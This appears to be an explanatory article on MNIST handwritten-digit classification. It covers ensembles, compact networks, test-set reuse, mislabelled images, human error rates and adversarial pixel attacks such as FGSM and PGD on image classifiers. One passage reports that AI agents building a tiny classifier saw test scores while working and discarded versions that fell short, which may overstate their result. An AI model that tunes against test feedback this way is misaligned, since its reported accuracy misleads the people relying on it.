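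A group of networks, called an ensemble, often does better than any one of its members. The usual method is to train several networks from different random starting weights and average their softmax outputs. If three networks give the correct digit probabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7, and give the rest to a single wrong digit, the first network alone would misclassify the image, but the ensemble would classify it correctly because the averages are 0.63 for the correct digit and 0.37 for the wrong one. Averaging helps only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes.

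LeCun and colleagues used boosting to make the members of an ensemble differ. They trained one copy of LeNet-4, a smaller relative of LeNet-5, in the usual way. They trained a second on images of which the first had classified half correctly and half incorrectly, and a third on images where the first two disagreed. The first network made so few mistakes that they needed distorted digits to get enough training images for the other two. Adding the three outputs gave an error rate of 0.7%, the lowest in their comparison. The system ran the second and third networks only when the first was unsure, so on average it needed 1.75 times the computation of a single network.

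### Nearest neighbours and support vectors

A nearest-neighbour classifier, the type Grother used on NIST's digits, needs no training. The simplest version measures the straight-line distance between images and gives a new digit the label of the closest stored image, or the majority label among the closest few. It is slow and uses a lot of memory, because it compares every new digit with 60,000 stored images. Straight-line distance also exaggerates small shifts, and LeCun and colleagues describe a remedy called tangent distance. This method estimates how small shifts, rotations and changes in scale or stroke thickness would alter each image, then measures how close two images can come when both may vary in these ways. A nearest-neighbour classifier using tangent distance had an error rate of 1.1%, about the same as LeNet-4's.

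A support-vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The boundary depends only on the training images nearest to it, which are called support vectors. To draw curved boundaries, one common version multiplies the new image by each support vector pixel by pixel, adds up the products, raises the total to a fixed power, and takes a weighted sum of the results. This has the same effect as a linear classifier that uses products of many pixels, but without listing all those products. Error rates were between 0.8% and 1.4%, depending on the version. This accuracy struck LeCun and colleagues because the classifier has no built-in knowledge of images and would do equally well if the pixels were scrambled the same way in every image. The standard version needed about 14 million multiplications per digit, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet-5.

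### How small a network can be

The network with 3.3 million parameters is far larger than ordinary digit recognition requires. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network, based on the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system, that reached 99.34% accuracy with 80,608 parameters. A standard photograph classifier with 11.2 million parameters, trained first on ImageNet, reached 99.38% in the same tests. The difference is four images out of 10,000, too few to show that the larger network is better.

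The network in *BitNetMCU with CNN* has 33,088 weights and reached 99.55% accuracy. It takes up 11 kilobytes, partly because most of its weights have only four possible values. The chip it runs on has 3 to 4 kilobytes of working memory, but storing all 64 of the network's feature maps at once would take 64 kilobytes. The program therefore finishes one map before starting the next and keeps only four numbers from each. It classifies a digit in 57 milliseconds. A version half the size reached 99.06%. The developer compared these versions on the test set, so the best figures may be slightly too high.

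The smallest of these networks fits in 1,957 bytes, including the code that runs it, which is about the size of two and a half uncompressed MNIST images. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents work together for 96 hours to build the smallest classifier that could reach 99.4% accuracy. The agents' network has 2,900 parameters, plus 30 scaling factors, and classified 99.41% of the test digits correctly. It passes the image through the same set of filters nine times, which adds depth with almost no extra storage. Training also restricts many of the weights to multiples of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, because repeated values compress well. The best human design known to Park and colleagues took 2,461 bytes. The agents never had access to the test images, but they received test scores as they worked and could discard versions that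 fell short. The network made 59 mistakes, one below the limit, so it might well miss the target on new digits.

A network can even work without multiplication. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) builds classifiers entirely from logic gates, the simple on-off operations of a computer chip. One with 260,000 gates reached 99.15% accuracy.

Training can also be very fast, though the quickest recent example doesn't reach 99% accuracy. *Polyharmonic Cascade* (2025) describes a classifier that is not a conventional neural network and takes about 1.5 seconds per pass over the training data on a consumer graphics card. It reached 97.5% after one pass and 98.3% after ten.

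These sizes are sufficient only for ordinary digits. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small network on adversarial examples, it assigned every image to the same class, although the same design could easily learn to classify unmodified digits.

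## Accuracy on the standard test, and the errors that remain

Published error rates on the MNIST test set range from 12% for a plain linear classifier to 0.09%, or nine errors in 10,000 images, for an ensemble of convolutional networks. An, Lee and colleagues (2020) reported the 0.09% rate in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, and it is still the lowest in commonly cited lists of MNIST results. Some of the older figures below come from a table of more than twenty systems that Keysers (2007) compiled in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*.

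| Classifier | Test error | Preprocessing or augmentation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12% | None | LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998 |
| Linear | 8.4% | Straightened digits | LeCun and colleagues, 1995 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.95% | None | Yadav and Bottou |
| One hidden layer, 800 units | 1.61% | None | Yadav and Bottou |
| Support-vector machine | 1.47% | None | Yadav and Bottou |
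| LeNet-4 | 1.1% | None | LeCun and colleagues, 1995 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% | None | LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.8% | Distorted copies | LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998 |
| Three boosted LeNet-4s | 0.7% | Distorted copies | LeCun and colleagues, 1995 |
| Support-vector machine | 0.56% | Straightened digits, shifted copies | Keysers |
| Nearest neighbours with flexible matching | 0.54% | None | Keysers |
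| Convolutional network | 0.42% | Elastic distortions | Keysers |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | None | Yadav and Bottou |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | None | Yadav and Bottou |
| Network with 3-by-3 filters, average | 0.31% | Shifted and rotated copies | An and colleagues |
| Best ensemble of nine networks | 0.09% | Shifted and rotated copies | An and colleagues |

The three systems with error rates between 0.42% and 0.56% are quite different, but all allow for variation in handwriting. The convolutional network was trained on newly warped digits at every pass, for a total of about 1,000 versions of each original. The support-vector machine was trained twice, the second time on 13 shifted versions of each support vector from the first round. The nearest-neighbour method lets each pixel of the new image match the best-fitting pixel in a small area of the stored one. Keysers concludes that handling this variation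 mattered more than the choice of classifier.

Newer networks depend less on altered training images. VGG-11 and ResNet-18, two standard designs for classifying photographs, got below 0.5% error without any. Augmentation still helps. An and colleagues trained 30 copies of a network with 5-by-5 filters under each of four conditions. They averaged 32 mistakes with no augmentation, 28 with random shifts, 27 with random rotations and 24 with both.

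### How the ensemble got to nine mistakes

The record ensemble combines networks with 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 filters. Three networks with each filter size vote on the digit, and the three group decisions then go to a second vote. The networks have no pooling layers, and their feature maps shrink only because the filters don't extend past the edges.

Nine mistakes is a best case, because An and colleagues used the test set to choose the ensemble. They trained each network for 150 passes and kept the version with the highest test accuracy. They then picked the ten best three-network groups for each filter size, again by test accuracy, and combined one group of each size. That allows 1,000 combinations, and the record belongs to the best one they found. Their averages show how much each step contributed:

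| What they measured | Mistakes in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One 5-by-5 network, averaged over passes 50 to 150 | 32 |
| The same kind of network, saved at its best test score | 24 |
| Three networks, one of each filter size, chosen at random | 20 |
| Nine networks, chosen at random | 19 |
| Nine networks, from the groups with the best test scores | 14 |
| The best combination of nine | 9 |

Voting reduces errors, but the drop from 19 errors to 9 comes entirely from selecting ensembles by their scores on the same images used to test them. The average of 19 is a better estimate of how such an ensemble performs, though it is still slightly too low because each network was saved at its best test score.

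The 0.54% result for nearest neighbours with flexible matching is much more trustworthy, because its developers chose all the settings on a separate set of postal digits and then ran the method once on MNIST. Keysers notes that MNIST has no official third set of images for comparing settings, which makes it tempting to try several versions on the test set and report the best.

### How precise the figures are

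Even without any selection, an error rate near 1% has a 95% margin of about 0.2 percentage points, so the published results for LeNet-5 with distorted copies, 0.9% in 1995 and 0.8% in 1998, are compatible. The usual formula for the margin is unreliable for counts as small as nine mistakes. It gives a margin of six, while an exact calculation gives a range of about 4 to 17 mistakes.

These margins are too wide for comparing two good classifiers, so Yadav and Bottou count only the images that exactly one of the two gets wrong. If A is the number of images that only the first classifier gets wrong, and B the number that only the second gets wrong, the first is worse with 95% confidence when

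A − B ≥ 1.7 × √(A + B)

If the classifiers were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and A and B would typically differ by about √(A + B).

In Yadav and Bottou's example, one classifier makes 200 mistakes and another makes 170. Suppose the first classifier alone misclassifies 40 images and the second alone misclassifies 10. The difference of 30 exceeds the threshold of 1.7 × √50, or about 12, so the first classifier is clearly worse. The comparison looks inconclusive if each total is given its own margin, because margins of about 28 and 26 make the two ranges overlap.

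The same calculation can be applied to real results, because Keysers lists every test image that four leading systems got wrong. The support-vector machine made 56 mistakes and the convolutional network made 42, including 20 that both made. The support-vector machine therefore made 36 mistakes that the network didn't, and the network made 22 that the support-vector machine didn't. The difference of 14 just exceeds the threshold of 12.9. Keysers instead drew many random samples from the test set, counted how often each system did better, and found a 96% probability that the network was the better of the two.

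A difference of four mistakes is enough to show that one classifier is better only if the two otherwise fail on the same images. If one makes 17 mistakes that the other doesn't, and the other makes 13 of its own, the difference is still four, but the threshold rises to 9.3. Four is borderline even when the classifiers share all their other mistakes, because the chance of four coin tosses all coming up heads is 1 in 16, so a difference of five would be safer.

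Comparing classifiers on the same images is also more reliable when researchers run many tests. The more classifiers they try, the more likely one is to do well by luck, so each result needs a stricter threshold. After 50 experiments, the margin of error on a 2% error rate grows from about 0.3 percentage points to 0.5. By contrast, the difference between the classifiers with 200 and 170 mistakes would still be statistically significant as one of 4,545 comparisons. This correction assumes that researchers plan their comparisons in advance, which they rarely do when each new design builds on the previous one's score.

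### Results on the restored test images

Nobody could have tuned a classifier to the 50,000 restored test images, so testing on them is a direct way to check whether 25 years of reusing the standard test set has inflated reported accuracy. Yadav and Bottou trained classifiers on the usual 60,000 images and tested them on both the standard and the restored test images. The names beginning with TFKR belong to entries in an online MNIST challenge.

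| Classifier | Familiar 10,000 | Restored 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| One hidden layer, 800 units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support-vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| TFKR-b, one convolutional network | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| TFKR-d, one convolutional network | 0.58% | 0.69% |
| TFKR-c, one convolutional network | 0.46% | 0.56% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
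| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| TFKR-a, an ensemble of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every classifier did worse on the restored images, by 0.08 to 0.41 percentage points. The ranking hardly changed, and the same classifier came first on both sets. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, as did LeNet-5 and TFKR-b, but each pair had been only four mistakes apart on the familiar images.

The familiar test set was also useful for choosing most settings. The same number of neighbours worked best on both the familiar and the restored images, as did the same settings for the support-vector machine. For networks with one hidden layer, the best size was 700 units on the familiar images and 1,100 on the restored ones, but this difference means little because networks with 300 to 1,100 units performed about equally well.

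Yadav and Bottou conclude that reusing the test set has made error rates look too low, but that the problem is "far less severe than feared". Some of the gap may instead arise because all ten results on the familiar set depend on the same 10,000 images. If those happen to be slightly easy, every classifier will look slightly too good. The images also aren't independent, because 48 people wrote almost half of them, so a few unusually neat writers could noticeably lower the error rates. Even if the images were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as LeNet-5's about once in 100 times.

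The age of the designs isn't clear evidence of reuse either. LeNet-5 predates most of the 25 years of experiments, yet its error rate rose by 0.26 points, compared with 0.10 for the much newer ResNet-18. In any case, the effect is small enough that the large differences in the first table are real, though the differences among the last few entries are less certain. The obvious way to check An and colleagues' ensemble would be to test it on the restored images, but they report no such result.

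### Ambiguous digits and wrong labels

Keysers's four systems had similar error rates but often failed on different images. Only eight images were misclassified by all four. A majority vote, with the convolutional network breaking ties, would have made 35 mistakes, compared with 42 for that network alone. So most of the remaining mistakes in 2006 were on digits that at least one existing system could read.

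Of the 215 mistakes in Keysers's lists that the four systems made between them, 153 were in the students' half of the test set and 62 in the census workers' half. The students' digits are harder, as expected, but the census workers' digits still account for 29% of the mistakes. The convolutional network made 18 of its 42 mistakes on the census workers' digits.

Some digits are ambiguous even to a careful reader. Keysers gives 3 and 5, 4 and 9, and 8 and 9 as pairs in which certain examples can't be told apart from the image alone. If an image is that ambiguous, a classifier can be right every time only by luck. One of the eight images that every system misclassified is labeled 9 but looks more like a 4. Keysers suggests that a classifier that answers 4 might be preferable, although the test would count that answer as wrong.

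Other mistakes may be due to the labels. NIST labelled each image with the digit the form told the writer to copy, so a label can be wrong if the writer copied the wrong one. Northcutt and colleagues looked for such labels with a small convolutional network. They trained it on the training set, then fine-tuned it on parts of the test set so that the probabilities for each test image came from a version that had not learned from that image. For each digit, they averaged the probability the network gave that digit across the images labelled with it. An image labelled 4 became suspect if, for instance, its probability of being a 9 was at least as high as the average for images labelled 9. They used the number of suspects to estimate how many labels were wrong, and sent that many of the most doubtful images to human reviewers.

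The reviewers checked 100 MNIST images and rejected 15 of the labels. For ten of those 15, most reviewers chose the digit that the network had suggested. For three, most chose neither the label nor the suggestion, and for two there was no majority.

A classifier that agreed with the reviewers on the ten clear cases would make at least ten mistakes by the official count. The record ensemble made only nine, so it must have matched the official label on at least six of the 15 doubtful images, including at least one of the ten clear cases. It might have detected real signs of which digit the writer intended. But selecting ensembles by their test scores also favours any that happen to reproduce wrong labels. A score of 99.91% is therefore not clearly better than one of 99.90%, and could be worse if the reviewers are right.

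Northcutt and colleagues found evidence of this problem in ImageNet. They compared 34 networks on only the images whose labels reviewers had corrected. The network that ranked first on the original, wrong labels fell to 29th on the corrected ones, and the last-ranked network rose to first. They did not run this comparison on MNIST, where ten corrected images would be too few to rank the networks.

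The algorithm may also have missed some wrong labels in MNIST. Experts who examined a sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs found problems with 16% of the labels. That rate is a poor guide to MNIST, since many ImageNet photographs show several objects and the right label is often debatable.

Another count quoted for MNIST, "at least four" wrong labels, refers to training images. Müller and Markert (2019) show four mislabelled training digits in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*. They trained a network on the whole set and then looked for the images whose labels the network gave the lowest probability. To check the method, they changed 3% of the labels, and the 2% of images ranked most suspicious all had changed labels. Random changes are easier to spot than natural mistakes, however, because they often give a digit a label it doesn't resemble. The four digits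 are examples, not a full count, and since they are in the training set, they cannot directly explain mistakes on the test set.

Wrong labels matter more as classifiers improve, because they make up a growing share of the images that classifiers still miss. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines sets of photographs that researchers collected because models failed on them. It estimates that 39% of the labels are wrong in one part of ImageNet-Hard, which is one of these sets. The last few MNIST errors probably include a high proportion of wrong labels for the same reason, but only a review of those images would show how many.

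### Human error rates

Comparisons between classifiers and people often use a human error rate of 2.5%, which comes from a different set of digits. In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, Simard, Le Cun and Denker report that two members of their group labelled 2,007 digits from US mail. Each got about 2.5% wrong, and they disagreed with each other equally often. *Human Performance on the USPS Database* (Chaaban and Scheessele, 2007) later reported 2.37%. The mail digits are unusually difficult and include the "butchered" characters mentioned earlier. Simard and colleagues note that methods with less than 0.5% error on other digits barely get below 4% on these.

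A second figure for human error, 1.5%, comes from the students' digits in NIST's original test set. It agrees with the 1.57% from the fast reading test described earlier. *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (2022) cites Simard and colleagues for a human error rate above 1.5%, while Keysers cites the same work for about 0.2%. Simard and colleagues give their NIST results only in a chart, which covers both the students' digits and an easier set from the census workers. The two figures may therefore describe different groups of writers, and neither was measured on MNIST, which did not yet exist.

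*An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* also reports a test in which its authors read digits from EMNIST, the larger set drawn from the same NIST collection. After a few days of practice, they still misread more than 1.5% of the digits, while their classifier misread between 0.4% and 0.8%, depending on its training images. They warn that EMNIST's digits look less like handwriting than MNIST's do, so people may find them harder.

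Clark and Clark (2019) did test people on MNIST images in *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error*. They shrank test digits to sizes from 1 by 1 to 28 by 28 pixels, enlarged them on a screen, and collected 10,000 answers. "Can't recognise" counted as a mistake. They summarise the results with a curve for the error rate at a width of x pixels:

error rate ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(0.95x − 6.5))

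This gives an error rate of about 50% at 7 pixels, about 5% at 10, and about two in a billion at the full 28. The last figure reflects the shape of the curve more than human accuracy. If all 28 sizes came up equally often, only about 360 answers were for full-size digits, too few to measure an error rate below 1% precisely.

The study by Pavlovic and colleagues comes closer, but its sample had a larger share of difficult digits than the full test set. Most people disagreed with the label in 3% of cases in that sample, so the rate for the whole test set should be lower. Students wrote half of the test set and census workers wrote the other half. If a quick reader got 1.57% of the students' digits wrong and none of the census workers', the overall error rate would be about 0.8%, though this is a rough estimate. Reading more slowly would probably lower it, while MNIST's smaller images might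 raise it.

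## How small deliberate pixel changes alter the answer

Small, carefully chosen pixel changes can make a network misread almost every digit it would otherwise get right. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), whose *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* first appeared in 2013, were one of two groups to report such attacks that year. They were mainly interested in programs that somebody has a reason to fool, such as detectors of malicious PDF files, and used digits as a visual demonstration.

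One attack calculates how the classifier's score changes with each input value, moves the input slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats, always staying within a fixed distance of the original. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library for such attacks, includes a demonstration with digits. A linear support-vector machine learns to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack alters a 3 step by step until the score crosses zero and the answer becomes 7.

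The other group was Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who introduced the name "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change r that would make a network give a chosen wrong digit, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. Finding the exact answer is hard, so they minimised

c · |r| + loss(x + r, wrong digit)

The loss is low when the network gives the wrong digit. A large c keeps the change small but may leave the answer correct, while a small c changes the answer but alters the image more than necessary. The search tries different values of c to find the smallest change that makes the network give the wrong digit.

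Szegedy and colleagues tested linear classifiers and networks without convolution, and for every image they found a small change that altered the answer. The average change was 0.058 for one network and 0.065 for another, both with test errors of about 1.6%. These figures are the square root of the mean squared change per pixel, so multiplying by 28 (the square root of 784) gives L2 sizes of about 1.6 and 1.8. Random noise is far less harmful. When noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, made the digits hardly readable to people, one network still classified 51% of them correctly.

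### Many small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets that are near almost every image but that ordinary test images almost never fall into. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation that applies even to a linear classifier.

Suppose a classifier separates 3s from 7s with a single weighted sum of the pixels, answering 3 if the score is positive and 7 if it is negative. Changing the pixels by δ changes the score by Σ(w_i · δ_i). If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving each one the full distance, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative. With n weights of average size m, the score falls by

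ε · m · n

If each of the 784 pixels can change by at most 0.1 and the weights have an average size of 0.02, the weighted sum can shift by up to 0.1 × 0.02 × 784, or about 1.6. Each pixel contributes only 0.002 on average, but all the contributions have the same sign. If each pixel instead moved up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions would cancel. With every weight exactly 0.02 in size, the typical shift would be 0.1 × 0.02 × √784, or about 0.06, 28 times smaller.

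If the score starts at 1, the classifier gives 3 a probability of 0.73. A fall of 1.6 takes the score to −0.6 and the probability to 0.35, so the answer becomes 7.

The calculation ignores the limits on pixel values. A blank pixel is already at 0 and can't go down, and a fully inked one is at 1 and can't go up. If the signs of the weights were unrelated to where the ink was, these limits would block about half of the changes in a black-and-white image. The score would then fall by only 0.8, to 0.2, and the answer would still be 3. The limits probably block fewer than half, because a correctly classified 3 tends to have ink where the weights are positive and blank paper where they are negative. To lower the score, the attacker has to reduce the inked pixels and raise the blank ones, which the limits allow.

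Goodfellow and colleagues altered images to fool a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate on clean images. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. To a person, the pattern of changes had no recognisable connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. ReLUs and similar units are almost linear over wide ranges, which makes the networks easier to train. When the researchers moved a digit further in a direction chosen to increase the network's error, the network's scores changed along nearly straight lines. The wrong answers persisted over a wide range of distances, which does not fit the idea that they occur only in tiny pockets.

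In a radial basis function network, which is a less linear model, each unit responds only to images close to a stored pattern. Under the same attack, such a network misread 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. It was also a much weaker classifier, because it could not recognise a pattern that had shifted or changed shape.

### One step: FGSM

If a network is nearly linear, a single calculation should be enough to find a damaging change. Goodfellow and colleagues called this calculation the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

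x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here ∂L/∂x is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, which backpropagation computes. The sign function turns each positive derivative into 1 and each negative one into −1, so every pixel with a nonzero derivative moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack then clips any pixel value that has left the valid range (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

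With a budget of 0.3, one step on four pixels might look like this:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Derivative of the loss | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.1 |
| After moving by 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| After clipping | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

Pixel 4's derivative is only a twentieth as large as pixel 1's, but both pixels change by the same amount. Under an L-infinity budget, changing one pixel less doesn't allow a larger change to another, so even a pixel that helps only a little is worth changing by the full amount.

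### Many steps: PGD

FGSM uses the derivatives at the original image, which may no longer be right 0.3 away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the derivatives each time:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∂L/∂x_t))

The step size is α, and Π moves each pixel to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. In their tests on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point within ε of the original image.

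Suppose PGD has been running for a while on the same four pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | 0.295 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Derivative at this point | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| After moving by 0.01 | 0.305 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| After returning to the allowed range | 0.300 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Pixel 1 started at 0, so its limit is 0.3, and the attack reduces it to that value. The derivatives for pixels 2 and 3 have changed sign since the FGSM calculation. PGD can reverse direction on those pixels, but FGSM can't because it takes only one step.

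When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many starting points around the same digit, the runs ended at altered images that were far apart but had similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence concerns L-infinity changes, and the conjecture doesn't cover attacks that work without gradients.

### Other ways to search

Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM's designers wanted speed rather than the smallest possible change. Their own attacks, one for each of the three norms, return to finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. They tested several ways of expressing that goal as a loss and found that the choice could greatly affect the results. Their attacks always succeeded on ordinary networks, with a smaller total change than earlier methods in every comparison. An attacker can also aim for a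 wrong answer with high confidence. This requires larger changes, but the resulting images are useful for testing whether an attack on one network also works on another.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes an attack that changes only a few pixels. It calculates how each pixel affects each of the network's outputs, then changes the pixels that would do most to produce a chosen wrong digit. Against a LeNet, it produced the chosen digit 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Each altered image took less than a second to make. The later Pointwise Attack, by Schott and colleagues, instead adds random black and white specks until the classifier gets the digit wrong. It then restores pixels one at a time, keeping the answer wrong, until it can't restore any more.

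The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), uses only the classifier's answers, not its gradients or scores. It starts with an image the classifier already gets wrong and tries random changes that bring it closer to the original digit. It keeps a change only if the answer is still wrong, so it follows the border between right and wrong answers, and it adjusts the size of its changes as it goes. If the classifier also reveals its scores, an attacker can estimate each pixel's derivative by changing that pixel slightly and observing the effect on the scores, which takes hundreds of trials for a single gradient.

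### How badly undefended networks do

The convolutional network of Mądry and colleagues, trained normally, classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 reduced this to 6.4%, which is lower than the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) measured the decline in accuracy at several limits on pixel change. They trained a network with two convolutional layers for two passes through the training images. The PGD attack took 20 steps of 0.01 each.

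| L-infinity budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The two attacks are almost equally effective at 0.02, as the linear account predicts. At 0.15, the classifier gets only about half as many answers right under PGD as under FGSM, so a straight-line approximation at the original image is no longer reliable. Mądry and colleagues also found that the most damaging direction becomes less related to the original gradient as the allowed change grows. The linear account explains why small changes can add up, but it doesn't fully describe what happens at the amounts of change researchers usually allow in MNIST tests.

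The PGD accuracies at the larger budgets may be slightly too high. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by only 0.2, so from a random start many pixels can't reach the edge of a 0.3 budget. The starting point matters little on average, since accuracy at a budget of 0.15 stayed between 32.36% and 32.54% over five random starts.

A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, is common for small colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, PGD with this budget cut the accuracy of an undefended network by Mądry and colleagues from 95.2% to 3.5%. On MNIST, the same budget falls between the second and third rows of the table, so the network by Hummel and colleagues would probably lose between one and five percentage points of accuracy, with mistakes rising from 137 to between 242 and 610.

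Other networks may lose much more accuracy at this budget. In *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026) tested a small Transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to combine. Its accuracy fell from 97.94% to 80.63% under FGSM at 8/255, and PGD might well have reduced it further. The team trained the Transformer with an unusual loss intended to cope with wrong labels, so the result doesn't show whether the design or the training made it more fragile than the convolutional network.

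Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each image and recorded the smallest change that made a classifier get it wrong. For a standard convolutional network with 99.1% accuracy on unaltered images, the median change was 0.08 in L-infinity, 1.1 in L2 and 9 pixels in L0. An attacker who can change any nine pixels by any amount can therefore fool the network on about half the test digits. Digits that the network misclassifies without any attack count as a change of zero in these medians.

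Their L2 results also show how much the attacker gains from different kinds of information:

| Attack on the standard network | What guides it | Median L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian noise | Chance | 5.2 |
| Pointwise Attack | The network's answers | 3.4 |
| One gradient step | The network's gradients | 1.4 |
| Boundary Attack | The network's answers | 1.2 |
| Many gradient steps | The network's gradients | 1.1 |
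| Transfer | Another network's gradients | 1.1 |

The Pointwise Attack does poorly on L2 distance because it minimizes the number of changed pixels instead. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, almost matches the best gradient attack, so hiding a network's gradients gives it little protection.

### Changes that fool more than one network

The last row of that table shows transfer, in which a change computed on one network also fools another. An attacker who can't inspect the target can therefore train a substitute and compute the change on that. Biggio and colleagues suggest labelling the substitute's training data with the target's answers, so that the two classifiers behave as similarly as possible.

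Szegedy and colleagues checked whether transfer depends on shared training data. They split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained two networks of different sizes on one half, and a third network on the other. They then altered test digits until the first network misread all of them, and showed the same images to the other two. These were the error rates:

| Change to the test digits | Different size, same training half | Same size, other training half |
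|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools the first network (0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same direction, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transfer poorly to other networks because they move the image just past the first network's boundary, and another network's boundary may be slightly further away. Larger changes overcome much of that difference. With them, even the network trained on completely different images misclassified 43% of the digits, while random noise of the same size barely affected it.

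Goodfellow and colleagues argue that altered digits that fool one network often fool another because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. To test this, they altered digits to fool a deep network and showed them to a linear classifier. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. If the linear classifier had picked among the nine wrong digits at random, they would have agreed about 11% of the time. The radial basis function network agreed with the deep network less often, in 54.3% of such cases. Similar weights explain much of this transfer between networks, but Goodfellow and colleagues accept that they don't explain all of it.

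Mądry and colleagues found more direct evidence by training the same network twice from different random weights. The gradients of the two copies pointed in somewhat similar directions for the same digit, but not for two unrelated digits.

Transfer also explains why ensembles, which reduce ordinary errors, do little against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve networks that differed only in their random choices during training. Under FGSM at 0.25, the ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack used the gradients of the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it used the gradients of just one member.

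### What a budget means to the eye

With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, an attacker can darken blank paper to 30% grey and fade full ink to 70%, which shrinks the difference between them from 1 to 0.4. The result looks dirty and faded, but a person can usually still read it. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of eight steps on the 255-step grey scale, which is hard to notice.

A budget of ε can reduce the contrast between full ink and blank paper to 1 − 2ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used roughly this reasoning to justify their budget of 0.25. Each MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate a shift of a quarter of the scale in either direction, and people read such images easily.

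An attacker with a budget of 0.5 or more can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square, because every possible pixel value is within 0.5 of middle grey. Any classifier will then give the same answer for every image, and that answer will be right for only about one digit in ten.

An L2 limit is harder to picture, because the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or the whole image slightly. Schott and colleagues describe the smallest L2 changes that fool the standard network as almost imperceptible. Mądry and colleagues show examples with L2 changes of up to 4, some of which could also confuse a person.

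Budgets between about 0.05 and 0.2 are more informative for comparing undefended networks than larger or smaller ones. At 0.3, these networks misclassify almost every image, so the test can't distinguish a slightly fragile network from a very fragile one. At 8/255 (about 0.03), the convolutional network in the table is still right more than 90% of the time.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

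Anyone can verify a successful attack by giving the altered image to the network. A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, and a better search may succeed. Mądry and colleagues cite earlier research that reported a trained defence kept 70% accuracy against FGSM with a budget of 0.7. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack must be lower, because with that budget the attacker could have turned every image into a plain grey square.

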